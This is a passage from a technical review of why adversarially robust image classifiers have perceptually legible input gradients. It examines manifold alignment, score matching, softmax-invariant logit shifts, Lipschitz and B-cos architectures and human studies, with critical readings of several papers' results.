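Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare explanations, which most researchers in this area have not done. They split explanations of digits into a part within the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. In 600 comparisons, participants judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. When shown two complete explanations of the same digit, they preferred the one with the higher score by 315 to 143. On CIFAR-10, they judged by 217 to 36 that gradient times input highlighted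 the object better than the raw gradient did.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because any combination of ten digit-shaped patterns is bound to have structure. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also hard to interpret, because multiplying by the input copies part of the photograph into the map. The comparison of complete explanations for the same digit is the most informative, and its result was less one-sided.

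*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. It reports that this set has far too many dimensions in networks that are easy to attack, and fewer in more robust ones. Samples from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. When a network accepts so many unrealistic images as bedrooms, many changes to an image can raise its bedroom score without making it look like a bedroom, and the gradient can point toward any of them.

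### What softmax leaves undetermined

The manifold limits which directions a legible gradient can take, but many directions along it have nothing to do with the class. Training on labels also leaves part of the logit gradient undetermined, whether the data lie on a manifold or not. Srinivas and Fleuret's teapot was one example of a pattern that anyone can add to every logit gradient without changing a prediction. The same holds for the gradient of any function g(x) added to all the logits:

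f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x), so ∇f̃ᵢ(x) = ∇fᵢ(x) + ∇g(x)

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations across all channels at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They explained the network with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In a photograph with a football, the original network's heatmap highlighted the ball, while the altered network's heatmap highlighted the upper-left corner. The same thing happened for other classes and photographs, although the two networks' predictions were identical. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities after softmax didn't change.

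Further training wouldn't repair the altered network, because the added term has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas think a milder version of the problem could also arise by accident. The added term doesn't change loss gradients, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that these can be unreliable too, because differentiation amplifies small, fast fluctuations in any output, including the loss.

So why do logit gradients have any recognisable structure? Srinivas and Fleuret answer by reading the logits as an unnormalised model of the data:

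p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one over all images and classes. Dividing this expression by its sum over the classes gives back the ordinary softmax. If all classes are equally common, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇ log p(x | y = i) = ∇fᵢ(x)

The left side is the *score* of the distribution of images in class i, the direction in which an image becomes a more probable member of its class. On this reading, every logit gradient is a score, though possibly of a very bad model of the data.

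The function g changes how probable an image is under the implicit model, but not the class probabilities. A two-class network with logits of 3 and 1 gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Logits of 103 and 101 give the same probabilities, but make the image e¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the implicit model. Softmax cancels this overall probability, so the network can't learn it from labels alone. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients are legible to the extent that the implicit model happens to fit the real distribution anyway.

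### Improving and worsening the fit

To test this, they needed to change the fit deliberately. The obvious objective is the average squared difference between the network's score and the true one, but nobody knows the true score of natural images. Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that, up to a constant, this objective equals

E[ tr(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖² ]

which involves only the model p and samples of real data. The first term adds up the second derivatives over all pixel values, and the second is a penalty on the gradient. Minimising both, a procedure called *score matching*, puts real images near peaks of the model's density, where the slope is small and the surface curves down in every direction.

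The second derivatives are expensive to compute in a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the first term from noisy copies of the image:

tr(∇²fᵢ(x)) ≈ (2/σ²) · E[fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x)], with v drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Lowering this estimate means lowering the logit of the noisy copies relative to the original. Without a constraint, this would put an infinitely sharp peak on every training image, so they also penalised very large values of the estimate. In anti-score-matching, the opposite treatment, they raised the estimate up to a limit.

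They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and generated images by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradient. They then used the GAN-test, which checks whether a separately trained classifier recognises the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
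| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The hypothesis predicts the results in the first three rows. Accuracy can't explain them, because the anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one. Judged by eye, the gradients followed the same pattern, and the anti-score-matched network's were the noisiest. The standard network's implicit model was so poor that it assigned a higher probability to noisy images than to real ones.

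The last row is awkward for this explanation, because the plain gradient penalty isn't designed to fit the distribution, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave its success unexplained. But the difference between the last two rows may not mean much. Srinivas and Fleuret also tried 20 combinations of settings for score matching, and 13 kept accuracy above 70%. Of those, 12 beat the standard network on the GAN-test, with scores from 61.5% to 85.6%, and the other scored 40.7%. Score matching therefore helped fairly reliably, but the results varied too much to rank it against the gradient penalty. None of the generated images were realistic.

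A more recent experiment by Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), reported in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, complicates the hypothesis. They used the same reading of the logits to train one architecture in 11 ways, with a mixing weight α that set the balance between classifying images (α = 0) and modelling their distribution (α = 1). They then compared saliency maps with clicks people had made to mark the informative parts of ImageNet photographs. The match was best at α = 0.3 and worse at both ends. The maps were scattered under pure classification and lost their focus on the object when α was too high.

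The ImageNet models worked on compressed versions of the photographs, so Chang Ortega and colleagues had to pass the saliency maps through a pretrained decoder to convert them to pixels. The decoder may add image structure, but it was the same for every α, so it can't easily explain the peak. If legibility depended only on fitting the distribution of images, the match should have kept improving up to α = 1. Fitting that distribution also means modeling background such as sky and grass, which doesn't help anyone see which part of a photograph is the bird.

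### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues combine the manifold and the density in a more precise account. They start with two definitions. Let u be random noise added to an image x, and let u_off be the part of the noise that leaves the manifold. An output f is off-manifold robust with constant ρ₁ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

so that noise off the manifold causes only a small share of the total change. The gradient is aligned with the manifold, with constant ρ₂, if

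‖∇f(x) − ∇_on f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

where ∇_on f is the projection of the gradient onto the tangent space. For the (1, 5) model with noise of variance σ² in both directions, noise off the line changes the score by 5u₂, with a mean square of 25σ². All the noise together gives 26σ². The first ratio is 25/26, exactly the share of the squared gradient that points off the line.

Their first theorem is that the two ratios are always equal in the limit of very small noise. The proof is a first-order expansion of f, so the theorem doesn't explain why any network has the property. It lets us translate a statement about how a gradient looks into one about how the network behaves. With larger noise, the equivalence also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

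The second theorem concerns the best possible classifier. If someone knew the true distribution of each class, they could compute the exact probability of every class for any image. This is the Bayes optimal classifier. When classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇ log p(y = i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each term on the right is the score of one class. According to Srinivas and colleagues, these scores all lie in the tangent space, so their combination does too. They then divide the image into a *signal*, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a *distractor*, the remaining pixels. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the background is a distractor and contributes the same amount d to every class's score. The probabilities sum to one, so d − Σⱼ p(j | x)·d = 0, and the background disappears from the gradient.

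The subtraction matters more than it may seem. Give the data on the line a little thickness, so that the second number is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 in both classes. Let the first number be normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. At the point (0.5, 0.1), the scores are

- positive class: (0.5, −10)
- negative class: (−1.5, −10)

Both gradients point mostly back towards the line. But their difference, the gradient of the log odds between the classes, is (2, 0), which points exactly along the line.

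This is a weakness in the hypothesis that legible logit gradients come from fitting each class's distribution. If a network fitted these distributions perfectly, its logit gradients would be almost perpendicular to the manifold wherever an input was slightly off it. Bordt and colleagues derive the same result for curved manifolds and propose comparing logits with log(p(x | y)/p(x)) instead, which divides out the overall probability of the image. In the thickened-line example, this removes the −10.

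Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients are legible if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, meaning the realistic changes to an input that affect its class. The hypothesis applies best to simple tasks with varied backgrounds. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal. With many varied classes, the background usually also carries some information about the class, so even the ideal gradient would highlight it.

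### Why robust training might have this effect

Robustness objectives treat all directions alike. Gradient penalties and adversarial attacks don't know where the manifold is, so why would they suppress the off-manifold part in particular? Srinivas and colleagues give the argument from the line in a general form. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so the penalty splits in two:

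L + λ‖∇f‖² = (L + λ‖∇_on f‖²) + λ‖∇_off f‖²

The loss L depends only on the data, which lie on the manifold. It limits how far the gradient's component along the manifold can shrink, because the network needs some sensitivity to tell classes apart, but nothing limits shrinkage of the component perpendicular to the manifold.

Proponents of this explanation acknowledge that they haven't proved it. Their evidence that robust training produces off-manifold robustness is experimental, and they have no rigorous theory of why it does. Such a theory is difficult because the same weights determine both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a deep network's gradient, so training may be unable to shrink the off-manifold part without disturbing the other. The argument also concerns the whole data manifold, but the best classifier's gradient lies only on the signal part of it.

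A construction by Bordt and colleagues suggests that any proof would need extra assumptions. They place the data on a closed curve that runs along the first coordinate for half its length and at right angles to it for the other half. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. A two-layer network that separates the classes with the widest margin makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first coordinate. The gradient is therefore tangent to the data manifold for half the data and perpendicular to it for the rest.

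Bordt and colleagues use this example to prove that perfect accuracy doesn't align gradients with the manifold. But the network's decision boundary is also the flat boundary furthest from the data, so no linear classifier is more robust. The example therefore shows that robustness doesn't guarantee alignment either. The off-manifold gradient also isn't noise here, because it correctly identifies the one coordinate that determines the label.

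A result from work on image generators indicates that ordinary training doesn't ensure accurate gradients. A classifier trained to tell two sets of samples apart estimates the log of the ratio of their densities. *DiffRatio* (2025) notes that this estimate can converge to the true value at every point without its gradient converging to the true gradient. It proves that the gradients do converge if they also satisfy a regularity condition near each point. Robust training may help by imposing a similar regularity. Wang and colleagues found that gradients turn less between the image and the decision boundary in robust networks, which fits this idea, though they didn't test the condition itself.

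### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account on real networks, Srinivas and colleagues needed an independent estimate of the score. They took it from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image x at noise level σ, then

∇ log p(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

They compared this with each classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from the activations of another image network and agrees well with human judgements. The LPIPS score is therefore a numerical proxy for legibility, although LPIPS was developed for photographs rather than images of gradients.

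They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, noisy images or Euclidean adversarial attacks, and varied the strength of each from zero to far too high. They used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image, then measured how much the output changed under random perturbations along that space and perpendicular to it. All three methods produced the same sequence as their strength increased.

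| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

Adversarial training of moderate strength removes most of the sensitivity that the task doesn't need. If training is stronger, the only sensitivity left to remove is the kind that distinguishes the classes. Networks trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images also became less accurate, and their gradients less legible, when adversarial training was too strong.

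The regimes explain two results that the norm penalties alone don't. Gong and colleagues found that gradients kept getting sparser as the budget grew, but their informativeness peaked early and then fell. The second result is Helland and VanHoudnos's all-ship network, which is the extreme case of excessive robustness.

However, the measurements support a weaker claim than the theory's. Srinivas and colleagues used perturbations of equal length on and off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an off-manifold perturbation is spread over 2,944 dimensions and an on-manifold one over only 128. For small perturbations, a network is equally sensitive to both when the off-manifold part of its squared gradient is 2,944/128 = 23 times as large as the on-manifold part. A network could therefore count as off-manifold robust in this test with almost 96% of its squared gradient off the manifold,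 the same share as in a random direction. The trend with stronger training is still informative, but lower sensitivity off the manifold than on it isn't evidence that the gradient lies mostly on the manifold.

The diffusion score is also an imperfect target because it describes the whole image, including any background, while the second theorem predicts that the background should vanish. Srinivas and colleagues tested that prediction with a variation on BlockMNIST, a dataset that pairs digits with irrelevant patches. They placed a letter "A" above or below each digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network. This is more direct evidence about the signal, although the letter was always the same and a real background would be harder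 to ignore.

### Describing the data or the decision

If legible gradients come from a good fit to the data, they may tell people more about the data than about how the network decides. Srinivas and Fleuret found an example when they tested how well gradients identify pixels that a classifier can do without. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the image's average value, and measured how accurate the classifier remained. They always tested the same standard network but took the gradients from each of their four networks in turn. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks explained the standard network better than its own gradients did.

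A map computed from a second network's weights can't show anything peculiar to the standard network. It can still predict the standard network's behaviour if both networks rely more on the object than on the sky. For a change as large as deleting pixels, it may predict that behaviour better than the standard network's own gradient, which is noisy and local. But if the standard network had learned an unusual shortcut that the second network hadn't, the map would miss it and look just as convincing.

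Bordt and colleagues note that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, though it has no connection to any network. They also found that networks trained on random labels learned some properties of the manifold, so some of the alignment comes from the images alone.

The CIFAR-10 comparison with diffusion models is more troubling. In the main version, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score of a diffusion model that ignores class. That sum can change in any way without affecting a prediction, so they measured similarity in a quantity that has no bearing on the network's decisions. Comparing one class at a time gave much the same result, but each logit also includes any component shared by all the classes.

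The same problem affects other tools. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that generating an image by maximising a logit means searching for a peak of the implicit density. When a test of saliency maps deletes pixels and records the change in a logit, it measures how much less probable the image has become under that density. They recommend recording the change in probabilities or accuracy instead. They also recommend avoiding logit gradients or, failing that, using them only with networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. Gradients from those networks would give a better picture of the data, but not necessarily of the decision.

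People who generate images want a gradient that describes the data. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the argument about softmax as a reason to guide an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier. It argues that the attacks used in training depend on the gradient and so keep it from being arbitrary. This is only partly right, because the attacks use the loss gradient and so don't directly constrain the part of the gradient that all the logits share.

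For the same reason, the shared part can't fully explain why gradients are legible in robust models. It cancels out of loss gradients, yet Tsipras and colleagues still saw edges and other relevant features when they plotted them. What remains in a loss gradient is how the classes differ according to the network. In a Bayes optimal classifier, describing those differences also describes the decision. Real networks aren't Bayes optimal, and the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues extracted from a standard network were useful for classification but invisible to people.

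Anyone explaining a single network can at least remove the shared part by subtracting the gradient of the runner-up's logit from the gradient of the top class's logit. In the altered VGG19, this would cancel the term that drew the heatmap into the corner. It also avoids a problem with loss gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret note that these are close to zero when the network is confident, so small irregularities can dominate them.

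## Is robust training necessary or sufficient for legible gradients?

If legibility depends on how closely a network follows the data, robust training should be only one way to get it, and should sometimes fail. To test this, we need to separate robust training, which is a procedure, from robustness, which is how well a network withstands attack. A little adversarial training may leave a network easy to attack, and a network can become robust without being trained on attacks.

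### Small perturbation budgets

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with maximum-norm budgets from 1/255 (one grey level) to 8/255, then ran a ten-step attack on each network.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
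| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even the network trained with the smallest perturbation budget had gradients that matched the photographs well when judged by eye, and it lost no accuracy on clean images. When the researchers raised the attack size to 32/255, attacks on adversarially trained networks often made an image look like another class, such as turning a frog into a deer, while attacks on the standard network only added noise.

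The 1/255 network still classified a third of the images correctly under an attack four times its training budget, while the standard network got almost none right. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) therefore overstates the case when it describes networks like these as having little to no robustness. The experiment shows that legible gradients don't need strong robustness, but they may still need some. It doesn't show that robust training is unnecessary, because every network with legible gradients was trained that way.

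A localisation test on bird photographs supports the idea that weak adversarial training is enough to make gradients legible. Aggarwal and colleagues used heatmaps to draw a box around each bird and counted how often it overlapped the true box by more than half. The boxes met this threshold for 60.4% of photographs with the standard network, 77.9% with the weakest adversarial training, and 69.9% with the strongest. This matches Srinivas and colleagues' finding that legibility peaks at moderate robustness and then declines.

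### Training the gradient directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment. They trained networks to have legible gradients and then measured robustness. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), gₜ(x))]

where fₜ is the logit of class t and gₜ is a target gradient. The network never sees a perturbed image. The cosine depends only on direction, so the loss doesn't directly penalise large gradients either.

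The simplest targets point from the image towards a representative of class t, such as the average training image of that class. A more principled target, which comes from diffusion models, is the score of class t minus the score of images in general, ∇log p(x | t) − ∇log p(x), at a medium noise level.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255:

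| Training | ResNet-18: clean | Euclidean attack | Maximum-norm attack | Vision transformer: clean | Euclidean attack | Maximum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Aligned with diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
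| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

So adversarial training isn't necessary for legible gradients. But the networks with legible gradients also became robust, and a larger λ increased both properties. If anything, this strengthens the link between legible gradients and robustness itself.

The example of data on a line shows why robustness and legible gradients might go together. The cosine between the (1, 5) model's gradient and the line is about 0.2. Changing the weights to (1, 0) raises it to 1 and also moves the decision boundary about five times as far from the data. Ganz and colleagues got a similar result with a small network on data along a line, where aligning the gradients raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.5%.

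The link isn't a logical necessity, though. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 100 · max(0, x₂ − 0.01)

At every point on the line x₂ = 0, the gradient is exactly (1, 0), which is as legible as a gradient can be. But at (1, 0.03) the output is −1, so moving 0.03 off the line is enough to change the classification. This is possible because a gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of a point, while robustness depends on what happens a short distance away. If legible gradients and robustness go together in real networks, it is because of the kinds of functions that training tends to find.

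The vision transformer aligned with class averages comes closest to such a function in these experiments. Its gradients looked more legible than the standard transformer's, but it classified only 0.2% of images correctly under the maximum-norm attack. It classified 13.7% correctly under the Euclidean attack, which changes the image much less, by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 instead of 1.7.

Another problem is that the test of legibility used by Ganz and colleagues is partly a test of robustness, so the two were likely to correlate. The researchers changed each image a long way along the network's gradient towards another class and checked whether features of that class appeared. In a fragile network, an invisible change is enough to make the network confident of the new class, and there is then little reason for the image to change further.

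### Borrowing gradients from a robust network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried something similar, training networks to match target saliency maps. But their best targets came from an adversarially trained network, and their loss also penalised the size of the gradient. Either could have made the new networks robust, whether or not the maps were legible. Their controls on CIFAR-10 help separate these effects.

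| Target map | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| None, but penalty on the gradients of all logits | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| SmoothGrad map of a standard network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| SmoothGrad map of a robust network, pixels scrambled | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Raw gradient of a robust network | 85.4% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
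| SmoothGrad map of a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |

At 4/255, the scrambled maps gave about 60% of the gain over standard training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the maps showed. At 8/255, nearly all of the improvement depended on the maps' content. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. As they scrambled more, the gradients became smaller but accuracy under attack fell, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation.

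Noack and colleagues conclude that legibility itself improves robustness, mainly because SmoothGrad maps worked better than raw gradients. But SmoothGrad maps of a standard network did no better than scrambled ones, even though some picked out recognisable parts, such as a bird's head and neck. The benefit seems to depend on the map coming from a robust network, and SmoothGrad may give a cleaner estimate of what that network uses. The experiments by Ganz and colleagues are better evidence for the conclusion because none of their targets came from a robust classifier.

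### Legibility by design

Another way to avoid adversarial training is to build the constraint into the architecture. A function f is *1-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) built networks from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. If the sign of such a network's output f(x) gives the class, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)| can change the prediction.

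The constraint alone isn't enough. Dividing the (1, 5) model by √26 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, but its output at (1, 0) is then only 0.2, so it guarantees robustness only up to that distance. Serrurier and colleagues therefore used a loss that also rewards a large difference in output between the classes:

E[f(x) | class −1] − E[f(x) | class +1] + λ · E[max(0, m − y·f(x))]

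The first two terms push the classes apart, and the last penalises any image whose output falls short of a margin m on the correct side. On the line, the best weights of length 1 are (1, 0). Training again gives the network a gradient along the data, without using any attacks.

The first two terms also come from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Serrurier and colleagues prove that for the best possible f, the gradient points along the path from an image to the one it is matched with in the other class. If the classes don't overlap and the margin is small enough, the gradient also points to the nearest adversarial example, at a distance of |f(x)|. The smallest successful attack is then a step towards a real member of the other class. The proofs apply to the exact optimum, which a trained network only approximates.

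On ImageNet, the gradients of these networks matched people's clicks on informative parts of photographs better than the gradients of more than 100 other networks did, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match people. The networks were 67% accurate, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for an unconstrained ResNet-50, and took three to six times as long to train. Following the gradient changed an image's class less convincingly on ImageNet than on simpler datasets, perhaps because ImageNet has 1,000 classes to transport between.

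Some of the other evidence is less reliable. Serrurier and colleagues report that the raw gradient and the SmoothGrad map of a 1-Lipschitz network are almost identical. Nearly identical maps should score similarly, but in one ImageNet test of how well maps predict the effect of replacing pixels, the raw gradient scored 0.240 and SmoothGrad 0.001.

These networks are robust by design, so they too show only that adversarial training is unnecessary. Their robustness guarantee varies in size from image to image, and the accuracy figures don't show for how many ImageNet photographs it is large enough to be useful.

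B-cos networks might be a better test because their design aims at legibility rather than robustness. An ordinary unit computes w·x, the product of its weights and its input. As *COMIX* (2025) explains, a B-cos unit instead computes

‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and x. With B = 1 this is just w·x. A larger B reduces the output of any unit whose weights point in a different direction from its input. *B-cos Networks* (2022) argues that the network can reach its maximum output only if the units in every layer align with their inputs. Training it to give the correct class a high output should therefore make its weights resemble relevant patterns in the image.

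For any one image, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplied by the pixels, and the matrix row for a class serves as its explanation. But this row isn't the input gradient, because the matrix itself changes with the image. For one unit with B = 2, weights of length 1 and c = cos θ > 0,

- explanation: c·w
- gradient: 2c·w − c²·x/‖x‖

A B-cos explanation equals the gradient only when the weights and the input point in exactly the same direction, so even a very legible explanation doesn't guarantee a legible gradient. The design also doesn't guarantee robustness, because it limits how large the output can be but not how quickly it can change. To be a counterexample to the claim that legible gradients require robustness, a B-cos network would need a legible raw gradient and poor accuracy under a strong attack.

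Other methods also leave open whether a model can have legible gradients without being robust. Score matching made gradients more legible without adversarial training, and multi-resolution optimisation produced recognisable images from standard CLIP models, although not from their raw gradients. The best candidate for legibility without robustness is still the face classifier with negative label smoothing in Smith, Torp and Breuer's study, but there is little evidence for it.

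### Skin lesions

Robust training isn't sufficient for legible gradients if it makes the classifier useless, as with the network that called every image a ship. It is harder to say whether a useful robust network can still have unreadable gradients.

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18s to distinguish melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion, using 2,400 training images and Euclidean attacks. On the whole, robust training helped. The standard network's maps were scattered, while the robust networks' maps fell mostly inside the lesion, and some highlighted the uneven colour typical of melanoma.

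Some maps highlighted hairs or dark regions of the image, and others were noisy. A third problem was that the results depended heavily on the perturbation budget. For one lesion, the map highlighted mostly hairs at a budget of 1 and shifted to the lesion as the budget grew. Budgets between 3 and 5 usually gave the clearest maps, and budgets from about 8 upwards gave very noisy ones. Even a budget of 4, which worked well for three of four example images, gave a noisy map for the fourth.

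Unlike the noisy maps, the ones that highlight hairs are readable, since anyone can recognise a hair. But hairs aren't relevant to the diagnosis, so if the network really uses them, the map is a useful warning.

Margeloiu and colleagues also found that maps differed noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed. They don't specify whether these networks were robust, so this isn't evidence that robust training in particular gives inconsistent maps, but it does make a single training run per budget a poor basis for comparing budgets.

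They also continued training the later layers of a robust network in the ordinary way. This raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and made the maps less noisy. They suspect that robust early layers are what matters. If the extra training also made the network easier to attack, this would be another case of legibility improving while robustness declined.

### Sparser maps and a filter that improves them

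Bhusal and colleagues compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each channel of an early layer with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original channels.

The table gives results for raw gradients. Sparsity is the Gini index. Output-side instability is the largest relative change in the map, divided by the change in the logits, under small perturbations that don't change the predicted class. Lower instability is better.

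| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
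| CIFAR-10, adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

The ImageNette networks are a weak test of robust training. They lost more than 25 percentage points of clean accuracy and still misclassified most attacked images, even though the attack budget was only 1/255. The CIFAR-10 robustness, however, looks too high. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the experiments by Ganz and colleagues classified 37.6% of images correctly at 8/255, while the CIFAR-10 network here classified 54.3% correctly at 0.1, a budget about three times as large. Bhusal and colleagues probably used a weaker attack.

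Adversarial training made the maps sparser. It also made them more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, but output-side instability increased on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a real trade-off, in which the explanation changes even though the output hardly does.

Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Robust training is meant to make the output change less, so it tends to shrink this denominator. For example, if a perturbation changes the maps of both networks by 10%, but changes the logits by 1 in the standard network and by 0.5 in the robust one, the robust network scores twice as badly although its map is no less stable. The measure also divides the change in each map entry by that entry's original value, which can exaggerate changes in sparse maps with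 many values near zero.

The smoothing block brought instability most of the way back to the standard level on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10. Filters that take the mean or median of neighbouring values worked better than the Gaussian filter on ImageNette, with scores of 2.52 and 2.55, but no filter was best on every dataset.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps. Each student saw maps from all three kinds of network for 20 images, without knowing which network produced each map, and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

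| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial + smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification based on this map | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible, side by side | 15% | 27% | 58% |

These ratings are much better evidence than a few pictures chosen by researchers, and they confirm that adversarial training makes gradients more legible to people. But the training raised the ratings only from "disagree" to about the middle of the scale, and some students described the resulting maps as sharp but incomplete. The ratings also measure only how convincing a map is, not whether it is faithful.

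The preference for smoothing is the most informative result on sufficiency. On the study's two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, networks with and without the smoothing block were almost equally robust, yet students preferred the smoothed networks' maps by about two to one. A small change to the architecture can therefore improve legibility with little change in robustness.

### Images grown from noise

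The strongest apparent evidence that robust training is not sufficient for legible gradients comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. It defines a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli sampled this manifold by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%.

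The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions, measures the dimension of the samples. It equals the number of directions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one is non-zero. On CIFAR-10, where the maximum is 3,072, real images of a class had a dimension of about 10, samples from a standard network about 3,060, and samples from the most robust of 18 networks about 250.

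They then compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in real images of the same class. For standard networks, the match was no better than for random directions, and for the most robust networks it was only slightly better. A network with 43.2% accuracy under attack at 8/255 produced unrecognisable noise for all ten classes. One with 60.0% produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71.1% also produced a recognisable deer.

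This seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, who got legible gradients from a network with just 4.5% accuracy at the same attack size. But they computed gradients at real photographs, while these samples began as noise and stopped changing once the network reached 90% confidence. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still mostly noise. The variances for standard networks cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform random pixels, which is 1/12. So the very high dimension and chance-level alignment of these networks' samples are largely what the starting noise would give.

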